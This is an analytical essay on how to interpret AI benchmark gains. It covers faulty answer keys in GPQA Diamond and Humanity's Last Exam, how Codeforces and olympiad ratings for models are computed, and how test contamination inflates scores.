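About 11 of the 57 points came before OpenAI released a reasoning model. The largest step, 23 points, came with o1. The later steps are harder to attribute because developers changed both the base models and the reasoning training.

GPQA questions differ in how much reasoning they need. In one sample question from Vals AI's prompt, the model must pick which of four proteins a father is least likely to pass on to his children. It can answer at once if it has learned which of them the mitochondrial genome encodes, because fathers rarely if ever pass on mitochondria. In another, the model must pick an energy difference large enough for an experimenter to tell two energy levels apart, given how long each state lasts. This requires the uncertainty principle and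 a short calculation. The shorter lifetime, 10⁻⁹ seconds, makes the energy uncertain by about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only one of the options is larger than that. *From the New World*'s essay *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* treats the test as a measure of information retrieval, which seems too strong given questions like the second one.

Leaderboards usually give one total for all three sciences, so they don't reveal whether a gain came from, say, calculation in physics or recall in biology. Vals AI does list some models twice, with their thinking mode on and off:

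| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 62.12% | 85.35% | +23.2 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super | 47.73% | 62.37% | +14.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.42% | 75.25% | +7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 69.95% | 76.26% | +6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.55% | 85.86% | +6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.26% | 80.30% | +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025) | 81.57% | 76.52% | −5.1 |

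Gemini used about 6,300 tokens per question in both runs, so it seems to have reasoned just as long with thinking mode off. The result therefore probably doesn't mean that thinking made the model worse.

The two Claude Opus models are a more useful comparison. The score rose by 9.6 points from version 4.1 to 4.5, both with thinking on and with it off. The exact match is luck, because each score has a standard error of about 3 points. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't explain the newer model's lead. Opus 4.5 may have more scientific knowledge, or it may be better at short reasoning, since Vals AI tells models to reason step by step even with thinking off.

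Reasoning and knowledge aren't fully separate, because reasoning training can also improve results on questions that need only a fact. In tests by Tu and colleagues, R1 was more accurate than V3 on the factual questions that both attempted, even though the two models learned from the same pre-training text. Writing at length may help a model recall what it already knows.

### Faulty questions in GPQA Diamond

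Rein admits that GPQA contains mistakes. Specialists disagreed with the answer key in 35% of their attempts at the full set. They explained their own mistake in a quarter of those cases, so up to 26% of the questions might be faulty. For the Diamond subset, he estimates that between 74% and 100% of the questions are sound. He guesses that specialists rarely agreed with the key for the wrong reasons, which would put the share near the top of that range.

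A rough calculation shows how much that guess matters. Suppose that 26% of the full set is faulty and that each of two specialists matches a faulty key only by luck, one time in four. Both would then match a faulty key on 0.26 × 0.25² = 1.6% of all questions. To reach 65% overall, each specialist would have to be right on 79% of the sound questions, so both would be right on 0.74 × 0.79² = 46% of the full set. About 3% of the questions on which both matched the key would therefore be faulty. But if the specialists shared the question writer's misconception often enough to match a faulty key half the time, the faulty share would be 15%.

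According to LabIndex, Epoch AI estimated that about 8% of Diamond questions may be invalid and that at least 90% of the benchmark is valid. LabIndex also gives a range of 5–10% for the invalid share.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong keys without judging the science at all. They gave seven benchmarks to 114 models and checked whether stronger models chose the keyed answer more often than weaker ones, as they should. For each question, they fitted a curve like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a floor and a ceiling added:

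$$P(\text{match}) = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ is the slope. The share of answers that match the key is $c$ among very weak models and $d$ among very strong ones. They fitted each question once with $d$ fixed at 1 and once with $d$ fixed at 0. If the curve with $d = 0$ fits better, stronger models match the key less often, which suggests that the key is wrong.

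Of the 165 Diamond questions left after the uninformative ones were removed, six failed this test. One is about which mistakes in genomics most often produce errors that are hard to spot. The keyed answer is "3 and 4", but the strongest models tended to choose "2, 3 and 4". Another is about what to do before simulating how a drug molecule binds, and both the keyed answer and the one the models chose most often look reasonable.

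Land and Bikel treat all six answer keys as correct, because only a specialist could overrule them, and suggest that the strong models chose well-designed wrong options. They may be trusting the keys too much. GPT-5.4, which they used as a judge, classified 81% of the questions that failed the test across all seven benchmarks as mislabeled or a matter of taste. At that rate, about five of the six questions would be faulty, although GPQA's keys had passed stricter checks than most. The method would also miss any wrong key that strong models reproduce.

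### Scores above the estimated ceiling

GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% is about 191 correct answers. If 8% of the questions are invalid, 182 are sound and 16 are not. Even if Astra answered every sound question correctly, it would also have to match the answer key on 9 of the invalid ones. Blind guessing would match about 4 of those 16, and would reach 9 less than 1% of the time.

The 8% estimate may be too high. It counts questions that *may* be invalid, and a reviewer who can't confirm an answer hasn't shown that it is wrong. If only 4% were invalid, a model that answered every valid question correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 97%, and Astra's result would need no explanation.

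The model may also work out which answer the question writer intended. Rein describes a physics question with a badly phrased premise and an error in one of its formulas. A physicist told him that the intended answer was still recognisable because it satisfied two general conditions. Multiple choice makes this easier, since the model only has to find the least bad of four options. Rein expects that gains beyond the true ceiling will increasingly come from predicting question writers' mistakes, which is a real skill but not the one readers expect a science score to measure.

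The model may instead have learned the key from its training data. On other benchmarks, Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model, agreed with 78% of the keys they had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. They consider accidental contamination and excessive tuning to the benchmarks equally plausible causes, and the answers alone aren't enough to tell which it was.

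The strongest evidence of contamination comes from questions whose answer keys are wrong in a way that nobody could predict, such as a typing error. A model that gives those same wrong answers was probably trained on them. Readers who don't have a model's answers to individual questions must rely on indirect evidence. In Vals AI's table, 17 models from eight developers scored above 92% on GPQA. All eight developers might have trained on leaked keys, since GPQA has been public since 2023, but it seems likelier that fewer than 8% of the questions are invalid or that many of the mistakes in the keys are predictable.

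### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) designed Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) to stay hard for longer, and describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. HLE has 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, and a private set for detecting models that have merely adapted to the public one. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest need a short exact answer. One question is about how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, while biology and medicine, physics and chemistry together make up 27%. A gain in the total score may therefore come more from mathematics than from science.

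Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, and a person reviewed a question only after leading models had failed to answer it. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two smaller or earlier versions of o1 for questions without images. An exact-answer question passed if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed if no more than one model got it right. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed.

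This filter pushed the first scores towards zero. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The exam's developers acknowledge that these low scores are partly by design. They attribute the scores above zero to randomness in the models' answers, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

The filter can also make a later gain look larger than it is. Suppose two models each solve 60% of a pool of questions, and the organisers keep only the 40% that the first model missed. If the second model solves a quarter of those, it scores 25% and the first scores 0%, even though the two are equally good.

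It is unclear how large this effect was for HLE. R1 wasn't one of the filtering models, and it scored 8.5% on the questions without images, hardly more than o1's 8.0% on the whole exam. If the filter alone had kept o1's score low, R1 should have done clearly better. The later rise to 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25.3% for GPT-5 therefore probably reflects mostly better models, though their developers could have seen the public questions by then.

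When the researchers grouped answers by length, accuracy rose with length up to about 16,000 tokens and then fell. They conclude that a larger reasoning budget isn't always best. But models may write their longest answers to the questions they find hardest, which would produce the same decline even if the extra text helped.

### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so a filter that keeps the questions models fail also selects for errors. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempted questions for Humanity's Last Exam had a wrong key. If all 3,500 of those had passed the filter, they would have made up 27% of the 13,000 questions that remained. The later human review would have caught some of them, but the organisers didn't expect reviewers to verify each solution in full. Reviewers spent only a few minutes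 per question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for scientific literature, used its own search agent and independent experts to check the answers to the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos also blames the errors on the rule that admitted only questions the models had failed.

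In reply, the Center for AI Safety and colleagues report that experts in their own audits disagreed on 15.4% of the public questions, and on about 18% of a subset in biology, chemistry and health. They argue that a single reviewer often lacks crucial information, such as a decades-old paper. When they counted every question with even one dissenting reviewer, the 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Some answers also come from contributors' own laboratory work, and the correct answer to some multiple-choice questions is the most plausible option rather than one the literature confirms. These are fair points about FutureHouse's method, but an 18% disagreement rate is still large for a test on which developers compete over a few points. The organisers plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling.

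The most thorough revision so far comes from researchers at Alibaba. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, accepted only 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood. They revised 1,143, some of which had errors only in the worked solution, and left 689 as uncertain. They then ran models five times on the text-only questions, before and after the changes. The last two columns cover only the questions for which they had changed the wording or the key:

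| Model | Original exam | Revised exam | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

We can also estimate from the table how many questions needed a new wording or answer key. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed questions and 9.95 on the whole exam. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 9.95/38.0, or about 26%, of the exam. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and the two Claude models give the same share. This is more than the 15.4% disagreement rate, although some of the changes only fixed notation.

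The revision could also favour models, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to find suspect questions and to support the corrections. Experts made the final decisions, but models will tend to match a new answer that several models had already suggested.

Among the questions that failed the first check, most answer keys in mathematics and in biology and medicine were either right or plainly wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, reviewers couldn't tell whether about two-thirds or more of the keys were right. A gain in mathematics on the revised exam is therefore easier to trust than a gain in physics.

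These scores date from early 2026, and newer models probably do better. Scores achieved with search tools belong in a separate column. The organisers removed questions whose answers a model could easily find online, but the exam is now public, so a model with web access might find the questions and their answers.

### From exam questions to research

For GPQA, "PhD-level" can defensibly mean that the leading models answer self-contained graduate questions more reliably than a specialist who has perhaps 15 minutes for each. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* notes that GPQA's validators held PhDs or were studying for them. The leading models now beat every published expert baseline.

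A gain on a science benchmark doesn't mean that the models can do a researcher's job, because an exam writer has already chosen the problem, supplied the relevant information and made sure that an answer exists. The Center for AI Safety and colleagues say that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) would show expert performance on closed questions but wouldn't by itself suggest an ability to do research independently.

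Wang and colleagues tested this difference with FrontierScience. The published version has an Olympiad part, with 100 short-answer problems by medalists and coaches from international science olympiads, and a Research part, with 60 open tasks by PhD-level scientists. A Research task should take a researcher at least three to five hours. In one, the model has to explain why chemists made a conducting polymer in two stages, how the second stage works and which features of the structure determine its properties. GPT-5 marks each Research answer against a ten-point rubric, and an answer needs seven points to count as a success.

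GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA, 77% on the Olympiad part and 25% on the Research part. Its predecessor, GPT-5, also scored 25% on the Research part, although Vals AI reports a GPQA Diamond score 6 points lower for GPT-5. The Research part has 60 tasks, so a score of 25% has a standard error of 5.6 points, and the tie could hide a modest improvement. Still, these scores give no evidence that a GPQA gain carries over to research tasks.

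The 25% is also an imperfect measure of research ability. Wang and colleagues rejected or rewrote tasks that OpenAI's internal models did well on, so the test is probably biased against those models, much as HLE was against the models used to filter its questions. A perfect answer may also lose points if the rubric is flawed. And because the tasks are written questions, the model doesn't choose a problem, run an experiment or find out that its hypothesis was wrong.

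Other tests come closer to actual research. Artificial Analysis lists SciCode, which has 288 programming subproblems from 80 laboratory problems, and CritPt v2, which has 70 research-level physics challenges and lets the model run code. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research workflows, contributed by experts from several sciences, that the model must complete on a computer. Epoch AI suggests going further and submitting AI work to the judges who already evaluate human work in each profession, as when official judges graded AI solutions at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A gain on tests like these would support a claim about research much better than another point on GPQA Diamond, and new scientific findings by AI would support it better still.

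## Reading a gain in competitive programming

Software marks every entry in a programming contest, and thousands of people have attempted the same problems, so a developer can estimate where a model would have placed among them. The result is a rating, such as R1's 2029 on Codeforces, and ratings have to be read differently from percentages of correct answers.

### Contest points and ratings

A Codeforces contest typically has five to seven problems and lasts two to three hours, according to *AetherCode* (2025), a programming benchmark from ByteDance and M-A-P. The site runs each submitted program on hidden test cases with limits on time and memory. A program that fails one test case earns no points. A problem is worth fewer points as the contest goes on, and each failed submission before a correct one lowers the score. Division 1 contests are for people rated 1900 or higher, Division 2 contests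 are for people rated up to 2100, and some contests combine the two.

Codeforces ratings resemble Elo ratings in chess. If competitor A has rating $R_A$ and competitor B has rating $R_B$, the probability that A finishes ahead of B is:

$$P(A \text{ ahead of } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten:

| Rating gap | Odds for the stronger competitor | Probability of finishing ahead |
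|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 895 (V3 to R1) | 173 to 1 | 99.4% |

R1 should therefore finish ahead of V3 in almost every contest. In a contest with six problems, reliably solving one or two more can be enough to do that, so R1 doesn't have to solve 173 times as many problems as V3.

Problems have ratings too. A contestant rated 2000 has an even chance of solving a problem rated 2000 on first seeing it.

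### Placing a model among people

Testers usually simulate past contests instead of entering live ones. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, used 54 contests with 387 problems. Each model had up to eight attempts per problem, and a bot submitted the programs to Codeforces itself, so they faced the site's real test cases. The researchers added up the model's points, deducted the usual penalties for failed attempts, and found its place $m$ in the final standings. The model's rating for that contest is the value of $r$ that solves:

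$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r - r_i)/400}}$$

Each term is the probability that a person with rating $r_i$ finishes ahead of a competitor rated $r$, so the sum is the expected number of people ahead. The expected place is that number plus one, but the difference matters only near the top of the standings. Suppose that 1,000 people rated 2000 enter a contest and the model comes 91st. A competitor rated 2400 has 10 to 1 odds of beating each of them, so about one in eleven, or 91 people, should finish ahead of that competitor. The model's rating is therefore about 2400.

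The tester also has to decide how to treat speed. Quan and colleagues assumed that models answer within the first minute and deducted nothing for time. In *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, the Codeforces user raoxj (2024) calculated how much this assumption could raise a model's rating. In one Division 1 contest, a person with a performance rating of about 2727 scored 2,492 points. A model that answered at once could have matched that score by solving the first two problems and having an 83% chance of solving the third, which was rated only 2100. These figures come from the first draft of a blog post, but a fast model's rating can indeed be well above the difficulty of the problems it can solve.

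OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) removes most of this advantage. For each problem the model solves, it gives the model the median score of the people who solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts. DeepSeek now does the same. For *DeepSeek-V4*, it used 114 problems from 14 Division 1 contests held in 2025, generated 32 programs per problem, and averaged the rating over all the ways of drawing and ordering ten submissions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 3206, GPT-5.4 3168 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3052. The 38-point gap between the first two gives V4-Pro odds of only 1.2 to 1 of beating GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek calls the two comparable. V4-Pro's rating fell by 287 points, to 2919, when DeepSeek lowered its reasoning effort from the highest setting to the next one, so the effort setting affected the rating much more than the choice between the two models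 did.

### Three ratings for R1

DeepSeek's rating of 2029 for R1 comes from ten Division 2 contests, with test cases written by experts. Two outside groups have also rated R1, using different problems and rules. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) draws on Codeforces and two international competitions and allows one attempt per problem. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses 403 problems from 14 informatics olympiads for school students and counts the best of eight attempts.

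| Test | V3 | R1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1134 | 2029 | 895 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 557 | 1442 | 885 |
| Zou and colleagues | 1283 | 1617 | 334 |

The first two tests give each model ratings almost 600 points apart, but their estimates of the gain differ by only 10 points. The third gain is much smaller, which may be partly due to the version of V3 tested. Zheng and colleagues rated a March 2025 update at 984, and if Zou and colleagues tested that update, their baseline was stronger. The type of problem probably matters as well.

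Comparing ratings from different tests is riskier still. OpenAI rated its reasoning model o3 at 2724, 695 points above R1's 2029. If both models had faced the same contests under the same rules, that gap would mean odds of about 55 to 1 in o3's favour. But OpenAI used 12 harder contests, four from Division 1 and eight that combined the divisions. o3 could run its code before submitting it, while R1 had no tools. For each problem, OpenAI also selected o3's ten submissions from 1,162 programs. The true gap could be larger or smaller than 695 points, and we can't tell which from these two ratings. Even OpenAI's own ratings for o1 vary, from 1673 in this paper to 2061 for the version released in December 2024.

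A rating's percentile depends on which people the tester counts. OpenAI puts GPT-4o's rating of 808 at the 11th percentile, while Zheng and colleagues report that a model rated 804 is ahead of 29% of contestants.

### How much comes from training and how much from selection

OpenAI's study lets readers separate two sources of a gain that a single rating combines. It includes o1, o3 and o1-ioi, a system OpenAI built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). To build o1-ioi, OpenAI gave o1 further reinforcement learning on programming problems, then added a hand-designed procedure for choosing among many candidate programs.

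| System | Codeforces rating | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | – |
| o1-preview | 1258 | +450 |
| o1 | 1673 | +415 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 1807 | +134 |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public examples | 2092 | +285 |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | +122 |
| o3 | 2724 | +510 |

The full o1-ioi system scored 541 points higher than o1, with 134 points coming from the extra training and 407 from selection. Much of the selection gain came from a simple filter that any programmer would apply.

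OpenAI presents o3's result as evidence that reinforcement learning can replace such hand-designed procedures. That is partly right, since o3 had learned to write slow but reliable programs and check its faster ones against them. But an appendix explains that a learned scoring function also chose which of the 1,162 programs to submit. The appendix lists how many programs were correct for each of the 102 problems, so we can calculate what o3 would have achieved without that choice:

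| Programs submitted per problem | Problems solved, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| One, chosen at random | 46 (expected) |
| Ten, chosen at random | 62 (expected) |
| Ten, chosen by the scoring function | 73 |

The model is the same in all three rows. On one problem rated 1700, only 9 of the 1,162 programs were correct, and ten random picks would have included a correct one 8% of the time. When the scoring function chose the submissions, the fourth was correct. The 2724 rating is therefore for a system that writes more than a thousand programs per problem, and a user who asks o3 for one program should expect weaker performance.

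The olympiad results show the same thing under official rules. At the IOI, contestants have five hours to solve three problems on each of two days. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the live 2024 contest. For each subtask, the system generated 10,000 programs and ran them on test inputs the model had written. It grouped programs that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups, and submitted programs from the top-ranked groups.

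o1-ioi scored 213 points, at the 49th percentile. Fifty random submissions per problem would have averaged 156 points, so choosing which programs to submit added 57. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. No contestant gets that many submissions, but the higher score means that o1-ioi had generated enough good programs for a gold medal and its selection method had failed to pick them out.

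OpenAI gave o3 the same six problems after the event. o3 wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, which is above the gold threshold, within the normal submission limit.

To guard against contamination, OpenAI used only contests held after the models' training data ended. It also ran an embedding search, which compares texts by meaning and can catch some reworded copies, and reports no matches. The o3 version tested on the olympiad problems was newer than the one with the 2724 rating and had more recent training data, although OpenAI says this data also ended before the olympiad. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI about these dates, except for o1-ioi's live score, which it earned before anyone had published the problems.

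*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) separates the two effects more cleanly. It describes two versions of Nvidia's Nemotron models specialised for contests. On the IOI 2025 problems, the smaller one scored 130 points before this specialised training and 291 after it. A procedure that repeatedly generates, tests and improves programs raised the score to 468. Training thus added 161 points and the procedure 177, and the model passed the gold threshold of 438.3 only with both. The larger version, whose specialised training used fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, scored 502.

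As with R1, a model trained for contests can lag in other programming skills. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, trained a small model on about 165,000 programming problems, originally from Codeforces and similar sites. It scored 87.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 74.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a model of similar size from Alibaba. But on SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, it scored 50.2% and Qwen3.5 scored 69.2%.

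### Weak test cases

Codeforces keeps many of its test cases hidden, so the makers of benchmarks often write their own. If those are too easy, faulty programs pass. *AetherCode* measures a set of test cases by its true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct programs that pass, and its true negative rate (TNR), the share of faulty programs that fail. A model that really solves a share $s$ of the problems will score:

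$$\text{score} = s \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1 - s)(1 - \mathrm{TNR})$$

Suppose all correct programs pass the tests, but so do 20% of faulty ones. A model that solves 30% of the problems scores 44%, and a model that solves 50% scores 60%. Both scores are too high, and the measured gain is 16 points instead of 20. Allowing multiple attempts inflates scores further. If each faulty program has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten will pass.

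Real benchmarks have had errors of this size. Quan and colleagues cite figures for CodeContests, an older collection, in which about 46% of the programs that passed the tests were still faulty. Most of the faulty programs were too slow, and only about 4% of the passing programs gave wrong answers. If the 46% rate applied to a model with a reported score of 40%, its true score would be about 22%.

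Newer benchmarks deal with the problem in different ways. Quan and colleagues submit programs to Codeforces, where they are judged on the real tests, but according to *AetherCode*, the site forbids automated access to its judging pages and limits how often anyone can submit. Zou and colleagues use the olympiads' official test cases, about 60 per problem. *AetherCode* combines automatically generated tests with tests that 67 experienced competitors wrote specifically to break faulty programs. The final tests correctly classify every one of more than 30,000 human solutions. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts added tests until the known faulty programs failed, and models may make mistakes that people don't. However, a second team of experts reviewed the tests for every problem.

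### Scores before and after a cutoff date

Contest problems are useful for detecting leaks because their publication dates are known, and a model can't have memorised a problem that appeared after its training data ended. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from three contest sites and records the date of each. A tester can then score a model only on problems published after its training cutoff, or after its release if the developer hasn't published a cutoff.

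Comparing scores from before and after a date can also reveal contamination. Codestral, a programming model from the French company Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones, a drop of 8.2 points. The benchmark had 511 problems from 13 months. If they were spread evenly, about 350 belong to the earlier period and 160 to the later one. The standard error of the difference is then:

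$$\sqrt{\frac{0.365 \times 0.635}{350} + \frac{0.283 \times 0.717}{160}} = 0.044$$

The 95% interval for the drop runs from just below zero to about 17 points. Codestral may have seen some of the older problems, but the drop alone is weak evidence that it did.

Even a clear drop can have a cause other than contamination. The later problems may be harder or have stricter tests. For some recent problems from LeetCode, one of the three sites, Jain and colleagues added test cases that had caught faulty programs there.

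A model's training cutoff can also be uncertain, because developers often continue training on newer material after pre-training, or update a model without changing its name. Some "new" problems may then have been in the training data, which would make the drop smaller or move it to a later date. The absence of a drop therefore doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated.

Comparing a new model with an older one helps to show how much of a drop in score comes from harder problems. Suppose that the new model scores 70% on problems published before its training cutoff and 55% on later ones, while an older model, trained before either set was published, scores 40% and 32%. The older model can't have seen any of the problems, so its drop reflects difficulty. Its odds of success on the later problems are 0.71 times its odds on the earlier ones. Multiplying the new model's odds by the same factor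 gives an expected score of 62%, so difficulty accounts for 8 points of its 15-point drop, and the other 7 need another explanation.

Jain and colleagues found that a DeepSeek base model with 33 billion parameters solved around 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September 2023, when DeepSeek's models came out. The DeepSeek models' scores stayed fairly steady on problems from AtCoder, another contest site. Several other models, including GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 family, showed no similar drop over the same months. Harder problems or stricter tests would have lowered their scores too, so leaked LeetCode problems are by far the most likely explanation for DeepSeek's drop.

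In *AetherCode*, by contrast, the 2025 problems were probably harder than the 2024 ones, so lower scores on them are weak evidence of contamination. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 33.7% on the 2024 problems to 25.0% on the 2025 problems. GPT-4.1 also fell, from 11.3% to 4.5%, even though its training data ended in May 2024 and much of the 2024 set was already new to it. The 2025 set also had only 56 problems.

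### From zero on hard problems to ratings above 3000

In June 2025, Zheng and colleagues reported that every model they tested scored 0% on hard problems (rated above 3000). The best model, o4-mini-high, solved 53.5% of medium problems (rated between 2000 and 3000). The team collected problems as contests took place, before solutions appeared online. Olympiad medallists then compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by people with similar ratings. The model made 34 more errors in choosing or designing an algorithm, and 25 fewer in turning a sound idea into code.

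Zheng and colleagues conclude that high scores come largely from precise coding and tools rather than superior reasoning. Their comparison of R1 with V3 only partly supports this. R1's lead was nearly 1,400 rating points in combinatorics, which depends on long derivations, and about 700 on problems with segment trees, a standard data structure. The lead was small in areas such as game theory, where solutions often depend on one unexpected observation. Reasoning training seems to have helped a great deal with step-by-step derivation but much less with finding the key idea.

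The 0% score also depends on allowing only one attempt per problem. OpenAI's appendix lists 22 problems rated above 3000. On average, a single o3 program solved them 1.3% of the time, so with one attempt at each, o3 would have solved none of them about three times in four. With ten selected submissions per problem, it solved three of the 22.

More attempts also help on easier problems. Zheng and colleagues found that o4-mini's rating at medium reasoning effort rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and access to a terminal. Zheng's team suspects that tools explain most of the remaining 385-point gap. Reasoning effort could also explain some of it, since o4-mini with one attempt was rated 323 points higher at high effort than at medium.

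Results on hard problems improved quickly after that:

| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems (June 2025) | All models tested | 0% |
| *AetherCode*, all problems (September 2025) | o4-mini-high | 35.5% |
| *AetherCode*, 20 problems that no contestant had solved | o4-mini-high | 3.8% |
| LiveOIBench (December 2025) | GPT-5 | 63.0%, ahead of 82% of contestants |
| LiveCodeBench (2026) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 93.5% |
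| Simulated Division 1 contests (2026) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Rating of 3206 |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't form a single curve. Still, a competitor rated 3206 should solve a problem rated 3000 about three times in four. DeepSeek's procedure gives no bonus for speed, so V4-Pro could hardly have reached that rating without solving many problems of the kind on which every model scored zero in 2025. However, it had ten submissions per problem instead of one.

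Scores on LiveCodeBench are close to the maximum. Raising V4-Pro's reasoning effort to the highest setting increased its score there from 89.8% to 93.5% and its Codeforces rating by 287 points. A Codeforces rating has no fixed maximum, but it becomes less certain at the top, where few people are strong enough to compare with. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro would rank 23rd among human competitors on Codeforces.

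### Live contests

A live contest rules out leaked problems if the organisers keep them secret, and developers can't adjust their system after seeing the questions. The world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) are the leading competition for university students. Each team has three members, one computer and five hours. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 finals, while the best human team solved 11. Yang and colleagues later ran their much smaller model on the same problems, and it solved 10 when they checked its programs against the official tests.

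The IOI offers a longer series:

| System | Olympiad | Live or afterwards | Score out of 600 | Gold threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 2024 | Live | 213 | About 360 |
| o3 | 2024 | Afterwards | 395.64 | About 360 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 2025 | Afterwards | 439.28 | 438.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | 2025 | Afterwards | 502 | 438.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, competition system | 2026 | Live | 535.4 | 361.12 |

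Nemotron-Cascade 2 passed the gold threshold by only one point, a margin that another random seed could erase.

The 2026 result is much stronger. Ginsburg reports that the system worked during the olympiad under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. It beat the best human score, 498.27, which no AI system is known to have done before on an IOI problem set. The limits did not cover computing power, and Nvidia's researchers had built the system specifically for this competition, so the score is better evidence of what a specialised system can achieve than of what an ordinary chatbot can.

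Scores from different years aren't directly comparable. The gold threshold was 77 points lower in 2026 than in 2025, which suggests the problems were harder, so the rise from 502 to 535.4 probably understates the improvement. Small margins also mean little when there are only six problems. The lead of 37 points over the best contestant is about a third of one problem, while the margin of 174 points over the gold threshold is nearly two problems.

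## How test material enters training and how far it raises scores

Most benchmark scores come from questions that have been online for months or years, rather than from live contests. The longer a question is online, the more likely some version of it is to end up in a training set.

How training data helps a model answer a test question depends on how closely the two match. Suppose a test question asks how long a 240-litre tank takes to empty if it loses 15 litres an hour. A training set could contain the same question word for word, a reworded version, or only other questions about tanks and rates. An exact copy lets a model answer from memory, a reworded version still gives away the solution, and the other questions only give practice on the type of task. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) treats such practice separately from leakage, since a model can practise a task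 without seeing any of the test's questions.

### Five routes

The first route is pre-training, for which developers collect huge numbers of web pages. Deleting exact copies of a test from these pages doesn't remove everything that points to its answers. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions, and text that other models generated from the questions as material that can remain.

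Fine-tuning is a more direct route, because the training set is small and consists largely of questions with answers. *Task Contamination* (2023) searched the fine-tuning sets of two early chatbots, Alpaca and Vicuna, and found examples of the very tasks that researchers were using to test how models handle unfamiliar tasks. Whole benchmarks can have a large effect at this stage. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three different sets. One was a mixture of 10,000 clean examples and three copies of six benchmarks:

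| Training set | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | GPQA Diamond (implied) | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 21.7% | 29.2% | 77.5% | 41.7% | 42.5% |
| 10,000 clean examples plus the benchmarks | 40.0% | 40.0% | 77.5% | 59.1% | 53.3% |
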